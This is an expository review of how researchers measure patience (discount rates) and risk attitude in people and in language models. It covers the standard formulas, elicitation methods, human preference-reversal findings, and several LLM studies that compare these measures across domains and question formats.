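# Do language models show the same patience and risk attitude across domains, question formats and actions?

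## Discount rates, risk parameters and what counts as consistency

Economists and psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and risk attitude by asking them to choose between a safe sum and a gamble. They use a series of such choices to estimate a discount rate, which measures how fast the value of an outcome falls as its delay grows, or a risk parameter, which measures how much value a person gives up to avoid uncertainty. Researchers now put the same questions to large language models and publish discount rates and risk parameters for them too.

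A discount rate or risk parameter is most useful if it holds outside the test that produced it. A model that is impatient about dollars might not be impatient about human lives, computing time or its own continued operation. The estimate might also change if the researcher asks the model for a price instead of a choice, or has it perform a task instead of answering a question.

### Value and delay

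Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, give the two formulas that dominate the field. Exponential discounting is

V = A · exp(−rD)

where V is the value today, A the later amount, D the delay and r the discount rate. Every extra day removes the same fraction of what is left. Hyperbolic discounting is

V = A / (1 + kD)

and its k is the discount rate that psychologists usually report. Take $100 due in 30 days. At k = 0.01 per day it is worth 100/1.3, or about $77 today. At k = 0.001 it is worth 100/1.03, or about $97. A rate means nothing without its unit of time: as Hardisty and colleagues point out, a k of 0.3 per year is the same as roughly 0.0008 per day.

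Over a month the choice of formula makes little difference, since the exponential version with the same two rates gives $74 and $97. Over a year, at 0.01 per day, the hyperbolic value of the $100 is about $21.50 and the exponential value about $2.60. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. A chooser with k = 0.01 who is offered $100 now or $120 in 30 days values the $120 at about $92 and takes the $100. If both dates are pushed back by a year, the values become $21.50 and $24.20, and the same chooser prefers to wait. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of the human literature, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) note that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, at least among models where the discount depends on the delay alone.

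Using the wrong formula can also make a stable chooser look unstable. Fitting the exponential formula to this hyperbolic chooser gives an r of 0.0087 per day from the 30-day question and 0.0042 from the one-year question, even though the chooser's patience has not changed.

### Value and uncertainty

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, define attitudes to risk by how a chooser responds to the spread of possible outcomes. A risk-averse chooser prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, a risk-neutral chooser ignores the spread, and a risk-prone chooser likes it. They compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, but almost nobody would treat them alike.

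To turn this into a number, economists often look at the curvature of utility, meaning how the worth of an amount to the chooser grows with the amount. A standard form is constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln x when γ = 1

Here γ is the risk parameter. When γ is zero, utility rises in a straight line with money, and the chooser is risk-neutral. When γ is above zero, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the chooser values a gamble at less than its average payoff. When γ is below zero, the reverse holds. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser values the same as the gamble.

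Suppose a fair coin pays $50 or $150, which averages $100. With γ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the amount. The roots are 7.07 and 12.25, their mean is 9.66, and squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of about $93. With γ = 2, utility is proportional to −1/x, where x is the amount. The mean of 1/50 and 1/150 is 1/75, so the certainty equivalent is $75.

"Relative" refers to scale. If both prizes grow tenfold, so does the certainty equivalent. So γ does not depend on the unit the good is measured in, and neither does k. Researchers can therefore compare estimates from choices about dollars with estimates from choices about lives or hours of computing time.

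The $75 value leaves out any money the person already has. If the person with γ = 2 also counts $10,000 in the bank, the same coin flip is worth $99.75 to them. A language model has no bank balance, so any γ for a model depends on an assumption about what the prizes are added to.

Studies also fit different functions. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), an early attempt to fit such functions to language models, used x^α for gains, where α corresponds to 1 − γ, and a second function for how a chooser distorts probabilities. Either function can produce a low certainty equivalent, so two papers can report different curvature for identical choices.

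### Finding the indifference point

Estimating k or γ takes more than one answer. The researcher first finds an indifference point, the amount at which the chooser values two options equally, and then solves the formula for the parameter.

Choice titration estimates the indifference point through repeated choices in which one amount varies. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, a brain-stimulation experiment, the immediate sum starts at half the delayed one and then moves to the midpoint between the last sum the participant accepted and the last one they turned down. Under that rule, if the delayed sum is $100 in 30 days, a chooser with k = 0.01 turns down $50 and $75 today, accepts $87.50, $81.25 and $78.13, and turns down $76.56. After these six questions, the indifference point is known to lie between $76.56 and $78.13.

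In direct valuation, the same chooser states what sum today is worth as much as $100 in 30 days. The answer is $77, so both methods give a k of about 0.01.

Hardisty and colleagues give an example of inferring a discount rate from choices. If a person prefers $10 now to $11 in a year, but prefers $12 in a year to $10 now, averaging $11 and $12 gives an indifference point of $11.50, which is an exponential rate of 14% a year. In direct valuation, which they call "matching", the person fills in the $11.50. The questionnaire for *How to measure time preferences* has a blank to complete ("Receive $____ ten years from now") in one condition. In another, it lists choices between $300 now and $250, $475, $900, $1,750 and further sums in ten years.

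Questions about gambles work the same way, but the researcher can leave more quantities blank. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) treats the certainty equivalent as the simplest valuation, but a researcher can also ask for the prize or the probability that would make two gambles equally attractive.

### From a model's answers to frequencies and utilities

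A researcher can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers, which is hard to do with people. A model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Ross and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times at temperature 1 and placed the indifference point where the model chose the immediate sum in half the draws. If a developer exposes the token probabilities, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from a single query instead of sampling. At temperature zero the model gives its most likely token, so an option with a 51% probability looks the same as one with 99%.

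Most such questions are forced choices between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the counts. To measure patience, they offered $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months, and fitted a smooth curve to the choices at each delay. If the curve for a 12-month delay gives a 50% chance of choosing the later payment when it is $1,250, the discount factor for that delay is 1,000/1,250, or 0.8.

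Outcomes without a common unit need another step. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a Thurstonian utility, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone: a mean μ plus random noise with variance σ². The chance that x beats y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ turns a standardised gap into a probability. With means one unit apart and both variances at 1, x wins about 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.25, it wins about 92%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the pairwise frequencies.

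Mazeika and colleagues used these utilities to derive exchange rates, the amount of one good that is worth as much as a unit of another. They did this by fitting a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each good. The logarithm is the γ = 1 case of the risk formula, so the fit assumes the same relative curvature for every good and cannot show whether the risk parameter differs between them.

Forced choice also has a drawback, because a chooser with no preference still has to pick an option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the option to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. These two responses made up between 48% and 100% of answers, depending on the model.

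When a model has no strong preference between two options, the order in which they appear may decide its answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented pairs of investments twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same slot both times. When one investment was better on both return and risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons. The rate was 14% when higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two options were about equal in fitted utility. This is a problem for titration, which steers its questions toward pairs the model values about equally, where position matters most. Asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers partly corrects for this.

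Ross and colleagues estimated parameters only for models whose choices moved in one direction as the sums changed. Of the nine models they tested, all now several generations old, three passed this check for delay and two for gambles. Mazeika and colleagues likewise left out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. Published values of k and γ therefore describe only models whose choices were consistent enough to estimate them.

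### Four grades of consistency

"The model is consistent" can mean four different things, and they are not equally demanding.

| Grade | What stays the same | How a researcher checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The answer to an identical question | Ask many times, with the options in both orders |
| Direction | The lean toward sooner or later, safe or risky | Compare the lean across domains or formats |
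| Rank | The order of the models from most to least patient or cautious | Correlate the two rankings |
| Parameter | The fitted k or γ | Compare the estimates and their margins of error |

A model can easily pass a repetition test, which asks the same question again, at temperature zero, so passing there is weak evidence of consistency. A model can also fail the test while its discount rate, k, stays the same. For example, it might split its answers 60 to 40 on a close question, then split them 60 to 40 again next week and yield the same k.

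Three hypothetical models might have k values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.01 per day for money, and 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.001 for lives. All three prefer the earlier outcome in both domains, and their order is the same, but each k is ten times smaller for lives. A developer could use the money test to pick the most patient model, but not to predict how many lives next year any of them would trade for one life today.

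Models can also keep the same rank order across domains while their risk attitudes reverse. For example, three models with γ of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 for money might have γ of −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1 for lives. Their order is unchanged, but all three avoid risk with money and seek it with lives. Comparing ranks also requires a reasonable number of models, because three would keep the same order by chance one time in six.

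*PriceBench* (2026), which tests how models weigh price, quality and brand when they book on a client's behalf, shows that the direction of a model's preference can stay the same while the estimated parameter changes. Six models were given the same choices in different formats, including structured data records, a different order of attributes and a request to reason before answering. The format changed how sharply a model chose and how many dollars its choices implied it would pay, but not which way it leaned.

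### When a different number is a fault

A chooser may have good reasons to discount money and lives at different rates. Money earns interest. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% should turn down $104 next year in favour of $100 today and should wait for $106, however patient they are by temperament. Cohen and colleagues conclude that choices between money earlier and money later measure the rate of return a person requires. Reading them as pure time preference takes strong assumptions, for example that people consume every payment the day it arrives. A hundred people whom a hospital saves today do not grow into a hundred and five by next year. (The hospital's budget can earn interest, so it matters whether a question offers lives or the money to save them.)

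Marginal value may also fall at different rates for different goods. The tenth thousand dollars adds less value than the first, while on many moral views the hundredth life counts as much as the first. Computing time beyond what a job needs may be worth nothing. These differences justify a different γ for each good, and they also affect k. If $77 today is worth the same as $100 in 30 days and utility is linear in money, k is 0.01. If utility is proportional to the square root of the amount, the same answer implies that k is only 0.0047 when applied to utility. A chooser who discounts the utility of both money and lives at this lower rate would show k = 0.01 for money and k = 0.0047 for lives, provided that each life counts the same.

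Circumstances can also change a person's measured discount rate, even when their goal stays the same. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) derives discounting from a chooser who only wants wealth to grow as fast as possible. A worker with no investment income, who is free for the next job as soon as the present one pays, compares pay per day, so $77 after 100 days is worth about the same as $100 after 130 days. This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.01, where k is one divided by the number of days until the earlier payment. If the earlier payment moves to day 1,000 and the later one still comes 30 days after it, the same worker's k is 0.001.

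People's discount rates vary from one domain to another. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* found only weak correlations between discount rates for health and for money. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024) reports that people discount food, drugs and sex more steeply than money.

These reasons can be used to excuse too much if nobody works out what they predict. Interest of 5% a year is about 0.00014 per day, which is too small to explain a k of 0.01 for money beside a k near zero for lives. Interest also makes a chooser less willing to wait for money, so it can't explain why a model would be more impatient about lives than about dollars. Changes in γ are harder to interpret. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to treat dislike of risk as separate from the utility of outcomes, but the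 curvature formula combines both in one number. When γ changes between domains, we can't tell from the fit alone whether the good's marginal value falls at a different rate or the chooser has become more cautious.

Differences between domains cannot justify different preferences when only the wording of a question changes. A researcher can offer a series of choices between $100 in 30 days and varying amounts today, or ask directly what amount today is worth the same as $100 in 30 days. The interest rate and the use of the money are the same either way, so a consistent model should show the same preference. This requirement, that equivalent ways of asking give the same preference, is called procedure invariance.

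Noise still has to be ruled out, because O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a stable preference can produce different frequencies under two methods if each method has its own amount of error. For example, a chooser with γ = 0.5 values the earlier coin flip at $93.30 and so prefers it to a certain $90. If random error with a standard deviation of $13 affects her choices, she picks the gamble about 60% of the time. If the error in the prices she names for the gamble has a standard deviation of only $2, about 95% of those prices are above $90, even though her preference is the same. Under the mildest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues make, a stable chooser's two frequencies only have to fall on the same side of 50%. Researchers seldom have enough answers from one person to check this, but they can sample a language model until they have enough.

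### Stated preference and enacted choice

Everything so far concerns answers to questions. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers or would choose when its answer has no consequences. An enacted choice is one the model makes during a task and whose consequences it then faces. For example, an agent with a fixed amount of computing time might use most of it on an early step and have to finish the task with what remains.

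The usual term for the contrast, "revealed preference", has two uses in this literature. Mazeika and colleagues reserve it for the analysis of choices and describe their own questions about which outcome a model prefers as stated preference. Mahajan and colleagues apply it to choices in written moral dilemmas, which they compare with a model's ranking of abstract values. In their design, the model gives both the "stated" and the "revealed" answer by picking from a list in reply to a prompt, without consequences for the model, so a gap between them is a difference between answers to two kinds of question.

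When choices are enacted, an agent that uses up its allowance early may be impatient or may have planned badly, and a k fitted to its spending would not separate the two. A competence check like that of Ross and colleagues matters at least as much here as it does for questions about money.

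## How consistent people are on the same tests

People are often cautious on one test of risk attitude and bold on another, so the same inconsistency in a language model may not mean that it has no real attitude to risk. Psychologists and economists have argued about the reasons for human inconsistency for more than fifty years. Their experiments show how much consistency to expect from people, and several of their explanations could also apply to models.

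### Several tests of one person's risk attitude

In a 2017 experiment, 1,507 people took six tests of risk attitude with real money at stake. The tests included lists of choices between gambles, a card game, and a game in which each pump of a balloon earned more money until the balloon burst. The share of participants who counted as risk-seeking ranged from zero on the balloon test to 79% on the card game. Only 13% of participants had the same attitude on all six tests. When the researchers shuffled each test's scores at random among the participants, about 9% still had the same attitude on all six, so most of the agreement came from tests on which nearly everyone was cautious.

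People's ranks were hardly more consistent, with correlations between tests of 0.06 to 0.34. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.34 means that the more cautious of two people on one test is also the more cautious on the other about six times in ten. With a correlation of 0.06, this happens barely more than five times in ten.

The researchers then fitted prospect theory to three of the tests. This theory adds distorted probabilities and a separate weight on losses to the usual curved utility. The median curvature corresponded to a γ of 0.90 in the card game, and of 0.38 and 0.14 in two tests built from lists of gambles. Rank correlations between the fitted parameters were at most 0.12. Differences in numeracy did not explain the disagreement, and correcting for measurement error changed little. Switching between strategies seems to explain part of it, since the same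 decision model fit best on all three tests for only 17% of participants.

Holzmeister and Stefan, in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave four tests to 198 students. One was the "bomb" task, in which a student collects boxes worth €0.50 each from a grid of 100 and loses everything if one of them holds the bomb. Another was a list of choices between a coin flip for €15 or €5 and various sure amounts. A student with γ = 0.5 should stop at 33 boxes and value the coin flip at about €9.30, while a risk-neutral student should stop at 50 and value it at €10. Estimates of a student's γ from two different tests agreed in fewer than half of the comparisons. Random choices drawn independently for each test produced a similar spread, although the students' scores did correlate across tests.

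Holzmeister and Stefan also asked the students how risky their choices had been, and the answers tracked the estimates from each test. A student who took more risk with the boxes than with the coin flip tended to know it. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that this is inconsistent only if the student meant to take the same risk both times. That is a fair point about the word "inconsistent", but a student can recognise that a choice was risky without having a reason to take more risk in one task than in another.

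### Choosing, pricing and matching

The best-known disagreement between methods is preference reversal, where a person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one, then later bid for each bet separately. People who chose the bet with the likelier prize often bid more for the bet with the larger prize.

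Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about two bets with almost equal averages:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 150 points, 25 in 36 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 in 36 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times, yet his lowest bid for A was 100 points higher than any of his bids for B. His bids for B equaled its top prize, with no reduction for the chance of losing.

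Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the pattern is that bidders start with the amount to win, which is 1,600 for A and 400 for B, and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

People also treat probabilities differently when they price gambles than when they choose between them. When pricing, they tend to show a "fourfold pattern" in which they seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses, so the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) found that this pattern vanishes when people choose between gambles instead. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, treat that finding as one of the main facts a theory of risky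 choice has to explain.

The same problem comes up without gambling. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, a reprint of a 1988 paper), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choice with direct valuation, which they too call matching. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reports the numbers from one of the problems in that paper. One programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up.

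A separate group of 170 people did the matching task. Suppose one of them says that the partial clean-up at $400,000 would be as good as the complete one at $750,000. The partial clean-up actually costs only $250,000, so this person prefers it. By this measure, only 12% of the group preferred the complete clean-up. Tversky and colleagues attribute the gap to prominence, meaning that the more important attribute (here the state of the beach) counts for more when people choose than when they match.

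A health-care experiment with 1,348 people, reported in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, found an even larger effect. Participants considered two treatments, one better for health and the other better on cost, and gave the figures that would make them equally good. They then chose between the treatments they had called equal. Members of the Swedish public picked the treatment that was better for health in 92% of these choices, and international experts on priority setting did so in 84%. If their figures had been merely imprecise, with errors equally likely in either direction, participants should have chosen each treatment about half the time.

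According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people's judgments of how strongly they prefer an option resemble their choices, while their pricing resembles matching. Their ratings on a scale fall between the two. A model's ratings might therefore disagree with both its choices and its prices, as people's do.

### Insurance and retirement savings

Most of these experiments use small sums or hypothetical problems. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) instead studied the benefit choices of 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. The employees chose how much insurance to buy for health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and how to invest their 401(k), an American retirement account. In each of these six decisions, the options could be ranked by how much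 financial risk they left with the employee.

The rank correlation between employees' choices was 0.59 for the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.40 for health and drug cover, and 0.23 for health and short-term disability cover. Their retirement account choices were almost unrelated to their insurance choices, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.06. Even so, an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as a detailed set of demographic facts, including age and pay.

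Einav and colleagues also estimated that just over 30% of employees could have made all six decisions with one level of risk aversion. This test was lenient because it let the general level of caution shift from one decision to the next, as long as it shifted equally for everyone. It therefore only checked whether people kept the same rank in caution relative to others.

The weak result for retirement savings could be due to the domain or to the way of asking, because both changed together. Employees made all five insurance choices on the same worksheet during the same enrolment period, but allocated their savings separately and in a different format. The link between health insurance and investments was somewhat stronger among older employees, better-paid employees and those who rebalanced their accounts, which suggests that some of the others did not fully understand the investment decision.

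All six of these decisions were about money. Einav and colleagues warn that the consistency they found might not extend to less similar domains. Their warning may also apply to patience, since people's discount rates for health and for money are only weakly correlated.

### Noise in choices and prices

Many psychologists have taken preference reversal as evidence that people have no stable preferences to measure. On their view, people construct a preference on the spot, and each way of asking leads them to construct a different one. Collins and James (2015) write that the phenomenon has resisted solution for decades. More recently, researchers have examined how much of it could appear even if preferences never changed.

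The unequal noise in choices and prices that O'Donoghue and colleagues describe can change which option most of a group appears to prefer, even when nobody's preference has changed. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer a safe option and 40 strongly prefer a risky one. A precise method might record the slight preference correctly 90% of the time and the strong one every time, so 54 people would appear to prefer the safe option. A noisier method might record "safe" for 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, for a total of 38 people.

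They applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more in which the same people both chose and gave prices. In 70 to 80% of the experiments, more people chose the safer option than their prices implied, which is the traditional finding. But under the strictest assumption about noise, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

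The beach example would also pass this kind of test. Both of its percentages are below 50, so they could have come from a group that mildly preferred the partial clean-up, if the group's choices were very noisy and its matching answers were not. The health-care result would not pass as easily, because each participant chose between options that they themselves had said were equal.

Comparing a person's choices with their own prices is also a much stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues did this for 84 groups of data and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. They assumed that preferences and errors follow a normal distribution, so a rejection could also mean that the assumptions about errors were wrong. Choices were the more cautious measure in about half of the groups and prices in the other half, which differs from the traditional direction. Choices tended to be more cautious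 when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and prices tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes.

So random error accounts for a good deal of the older evidence on groups, but probably not for everything that individuals do.

### Options that are hard to compare

Shubatt and Yang propose that difficulty in comparing options biases the prices people put on them, as well as making choices noisy. Two options are easy to compare when one is better in every respect, or when they differ in only a small way. They are hard to compare when a large advantage has to be weighed against a large disadvantage. In a choice between two options, difficulty produces errors in both directions. When people value an option against a list of prices, difficulty pulls their answer toward the middle of the list.

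Suppose a risk-neutral person compares a 90% chance of $10 with a 20% chance of $40. The first bet is worth $9 to her and the second $8, so she tends to choose the first. She then prices each bet on a list that runs from zero to its prize. The first bet is easy to price because it is nearly a sure $10, so suppose her answer moves only 5% of the way toward the middle of its list, to $8.80. The second is much harder to compare with sure money. If her answer moves 20% of the way toward the middle of its list, $20, she prices it at $10.40. Her prices then rank the second bet above the first, even though her preferences haven't changed.

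If this explanation is right, the reversal should disappear when the researcher instead asks what chance of winning $40 would be as good as each bet. The second bet is itself a 20% chance of $40, so she can easily answer 20%. The first is worth a 22.5% chance, and any pull toward the middle of the scale would only raise her answer. She would therefore rate the first bet higher, which agrees with her choice. Shubatt and Yang ran this kind of experiment, and the overall reversals disappeared when people gave probabilities instead of prices.

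They found the same for patience. When people answered with a delay instead of a sum of money, their valuations of delayed payments no longer contradicted their choices.

A shift in answers toward the middle of the list also changes the measured shape of the discount curve. Someone who discounts exponentially at 0.01 per day values $100 at $74 if it is delayed by 30 days and at $2.60 if it is delayed by a year. If his answers on a list from $0 to $100 move 20% of the way toward $50, he reports $69 and $12. These answers imply a rate of 0.012 per day for the month and 0.006 for the year. The falling rate looks like hyperbolic discounting, although he discounts every day at the same rate. In the experiments, the hyperbolic pattern reversed when people stated delays. Relative to the usual method, they overvalued short delays and undervalued long ones.

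People were also 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated choice question when the trade-off was hardest than when it was easiest.

### The human standard

Two methods can disagree even when a person has a preference. One method may be noisier than the other or biased, or the person may have meant to take more risk in one of the tasks. Cailloux and Destercke suggest that preferences may also be real but incomplete. They define a preference as favoring one option over another even after changes that should not matter, such as how the question is asked. By this definition, someone may have a firm preference between $50 and $100 but none between the two ways of cleaning the beach.

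These explanations suggest that people's preferences may be more stable than their answers, but they don't make the measurements more accurate. If a price list pulls answers toward its middle, the k or γ that a researcher fits to them is wrong even when the underlying preference is stable. Asking a language model the same question hundreds of times averages out random error but doesn't remove this bias.

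Models can therefore be as consistent as people without being very consistent. If models' rankings by caution on two risk tests correlated at 0.3, they would be about as consistent as the participants in the 2017 experiment were on the more strongly correlated pairs of tests. A developer who used one of those tests to pick the more cautious of two models would still pick the less cautious one on the other test roughly four times in ten.

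## Patience measured with money under different question formats

Researchers who offer language models a choice between money sooner and money later have reached opposite conclusions about whether the models are more or less patient than people. Two early studies found GPT models much less patient. In 2026, another team gave several newer models a standard questionnaire and found them much more patient. All three studies asked about payments, so a change of domain cannot explain the difference. But the studies used different delays, amounts, wordings and models, and they compared the models with different groups of people.

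### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants who are paid in tokens, a made-up currency. They offered the models a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger amount one to 36 months after that, calculated at an annual interest rate of 5% to 200%. At 100%, for example, the model could have 1,000 tokens in a month or 2,000 a year later. They listed the earlier payment first in half of the trials, and they repeated the experiment in 22 languages.

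GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed whether the interest rate was 5% or 200%. It did respond to the amounts when both payments came at the same time, so it could tell which was larger. No discount rate describes these choices, because anyone who discounts at a fixed rate will wait once the later payment is large enough.

GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it took the later payment only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was above 100% a year in every language. When Goli and Singh asked in English about dollars instead of tokens, the rate was 119%, which means that $1,000 in a year is worth $457 now. The American studies they used for comparison found rates of 4% to 30% for people. In Danish kroner, GPT-4's rate was 129%, compared with 25% to 28% in two studies of Danes.

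GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can talk about the future in the present tense, than in languages such as English and Spanish, which usually mark the future. Its estimated annual discount rate was 172% to 195% in the first group and 195% to 221% in the second. Economists have reported a similar pattern among speakers of these languages. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had a larger effect. It then chose the later payment 34.5% of the time, and the rates for both groups fell below 150%. The ranking of the languages by patience also depended on the model and on whether it was asked to reason step by step.

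Ross and colleagues kept the later payment at $1,000 and varied the immediate one between $0 and $1,000, with delays from one month to 50 years. All three models that passed the study's consistency check discounted more steeply than people had in earlier experiments.

### A curve for GPT-4o and an average for Qwen3

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 now and a varying sum later. Its indifference points lay close to a hyperbolic curve, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. With a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.002 per day, for instance, a model would be indifferent between $1,000 now and about $1,060 in one month, or about $4,650 in five years.

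A good hyperbolic fit is evidence that one number, k, can describe a model's patience over a range of delays. People's answers to price lists can look hyperbolic just because they drift toward the middle of the list, but Mazeika and colleagues showed GPT-4o one pair of options at a time, which makes that explanation less likely. However, they used only one kind of question, so the fit does not show that the same k would describe GPT-4o's answers to another kind.

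Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked Qwen3-32B for advice instead of a preference. They told the model that the user could take one sum now or another after a delay, and asked which the user should choose. The delays ran from one hour to ten years, and the later sum was between one and 100 times the immediate one. They repeated each pair at eight scales, so $100 against $200 also appeared as $30 against $60 and as $800 against $1,600. This design can separate the effect of the ratio between two sums from the effect of their size.

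Qwen3-32B recommended waiting only when the delayed sum was, on average, at least 2.67 times the immediate sum. This average is a geometric mean over the 12 delays, which keeps the longest delays from dominating. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of about 0.005 to 0.007 would give roughly the same average on these questions, but so would many discounters with differently shaped curves.

Mráz and Shenk also changed the model's patience by altering its internal activations. They recorded the activations on pairs of short-term and long-term answers, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and what position it wants in ten years, and computed the average difference between the two. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answered the money questions lowered the required ratio to 1.12, and subtracting it raised the ratio to 8.34. A random change of the same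 size had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

This suggests that the model's answers about planning and its answers about money share some internal mechanisms. Mráz and Shenk caution that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the shared mechanisms may not be about time alone. The intervention was also large, at a third to two thirds of the activations' normal size.

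### The Kirby questionnaire

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used several tests of patience, including two that share the same immediate sums and delays. The first was the Monetary Choice Questionnaire of the psychologist Kris Kirby, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Each item corresponds to the k at which a hyperbolic chooser would be indifferent:

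k = (later sum / immediate sum − 1) / delay in days

For a choice between $31 today and $85 in seven days, this gives a k of 0.25. Someone with a lower k should wait, and someone with a higher k should take the $31. To score the questionnaire, the researcher tries a list of values for k and picks the one that agrees with the most answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The human figures come from a 1999 experiment in which Kirby and colleagues compared people in treatment for heroin addiction with people who did not use drugs.

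| Respondent | k per day | Answers that agree with k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% |
| People in treatment for heroin addiction | 0.025 | 94% |

On this test, the models discounted five to eight times less steeply than the people who did not use drugs and gave answers that were almost as consistent.

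However, a model could get the same score while ignoring the delays. The questionnaire pairs short delays with large premiums and long delays with small ones, ranging from $85 in a week instead of $31 today to $55 in 117 days instead of $54 today. The later sum is at least 20% larger in 18 of the 27 items and at most 14% larger in the other nine. A model that ignores the delay and waits whenever it gains 15% or more will wait on those 18 items and refuse on the other nine, which gives a k of about 0.0016 and perfect consistency. A human could do this too, but it is a more serious concern for models because some of them handle delays badly on other tests.

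### Searching for the switching point

In the second test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a form of choice titration that they call the decision-boundary method. They kept each questionnaire item's immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until they found the amount at which the model switched its choice.

Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 items. Its median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score, the mean was 0.076, and the highest was 0.657. Since the shortest delay is a week, a k that high means the model chose to wait only when the later payment was at least 5.6 times the immediate one.

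Both results can be true of one model, because the questionnaire never offers more than a 14% premium for delays longer than 91 days. A model that chooses $54 today over $55 in 117 days might switch at $60 or only at $170. The questionnaire records the same refusal either way, but k would be about 0.001 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. The scoring also counts how many answers disagree with the best k and ignores how far off they are. A few very impatient answers therefore barely change the questionnaire score, but they greatly raise the mean from the search.

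The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret because it had a switching point on only eight items. Rios-Sialer and colleagues read a missing switching point as extreme impatience, where the model takes the immediate sum even when the later one is 20 times larger. But a model that always waits has no switching point either. In one variant of the test, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. The 19 items without a switching point may therefore include some on which it would have waited for no extra money.

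On the eight remaining items, Qwen3-8B's median k was 0.057, which makes it look less patient than Qwen3-4B. The questionnaire put the two models in the opposite order, so using it to predict which of them would switch sooner in the search would have given the wrong answer. With only two models and different sets of items, this is weak evidence about ranks in general.

Requiring an explanation before the answer reduced the number of items with a switching point from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. Some of Qwen3-4B's answers were extremely impatient. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its explanation was that it could use the money for immediate needs. When the later payment was only $85, its explanation was possible inflation over the seven days.

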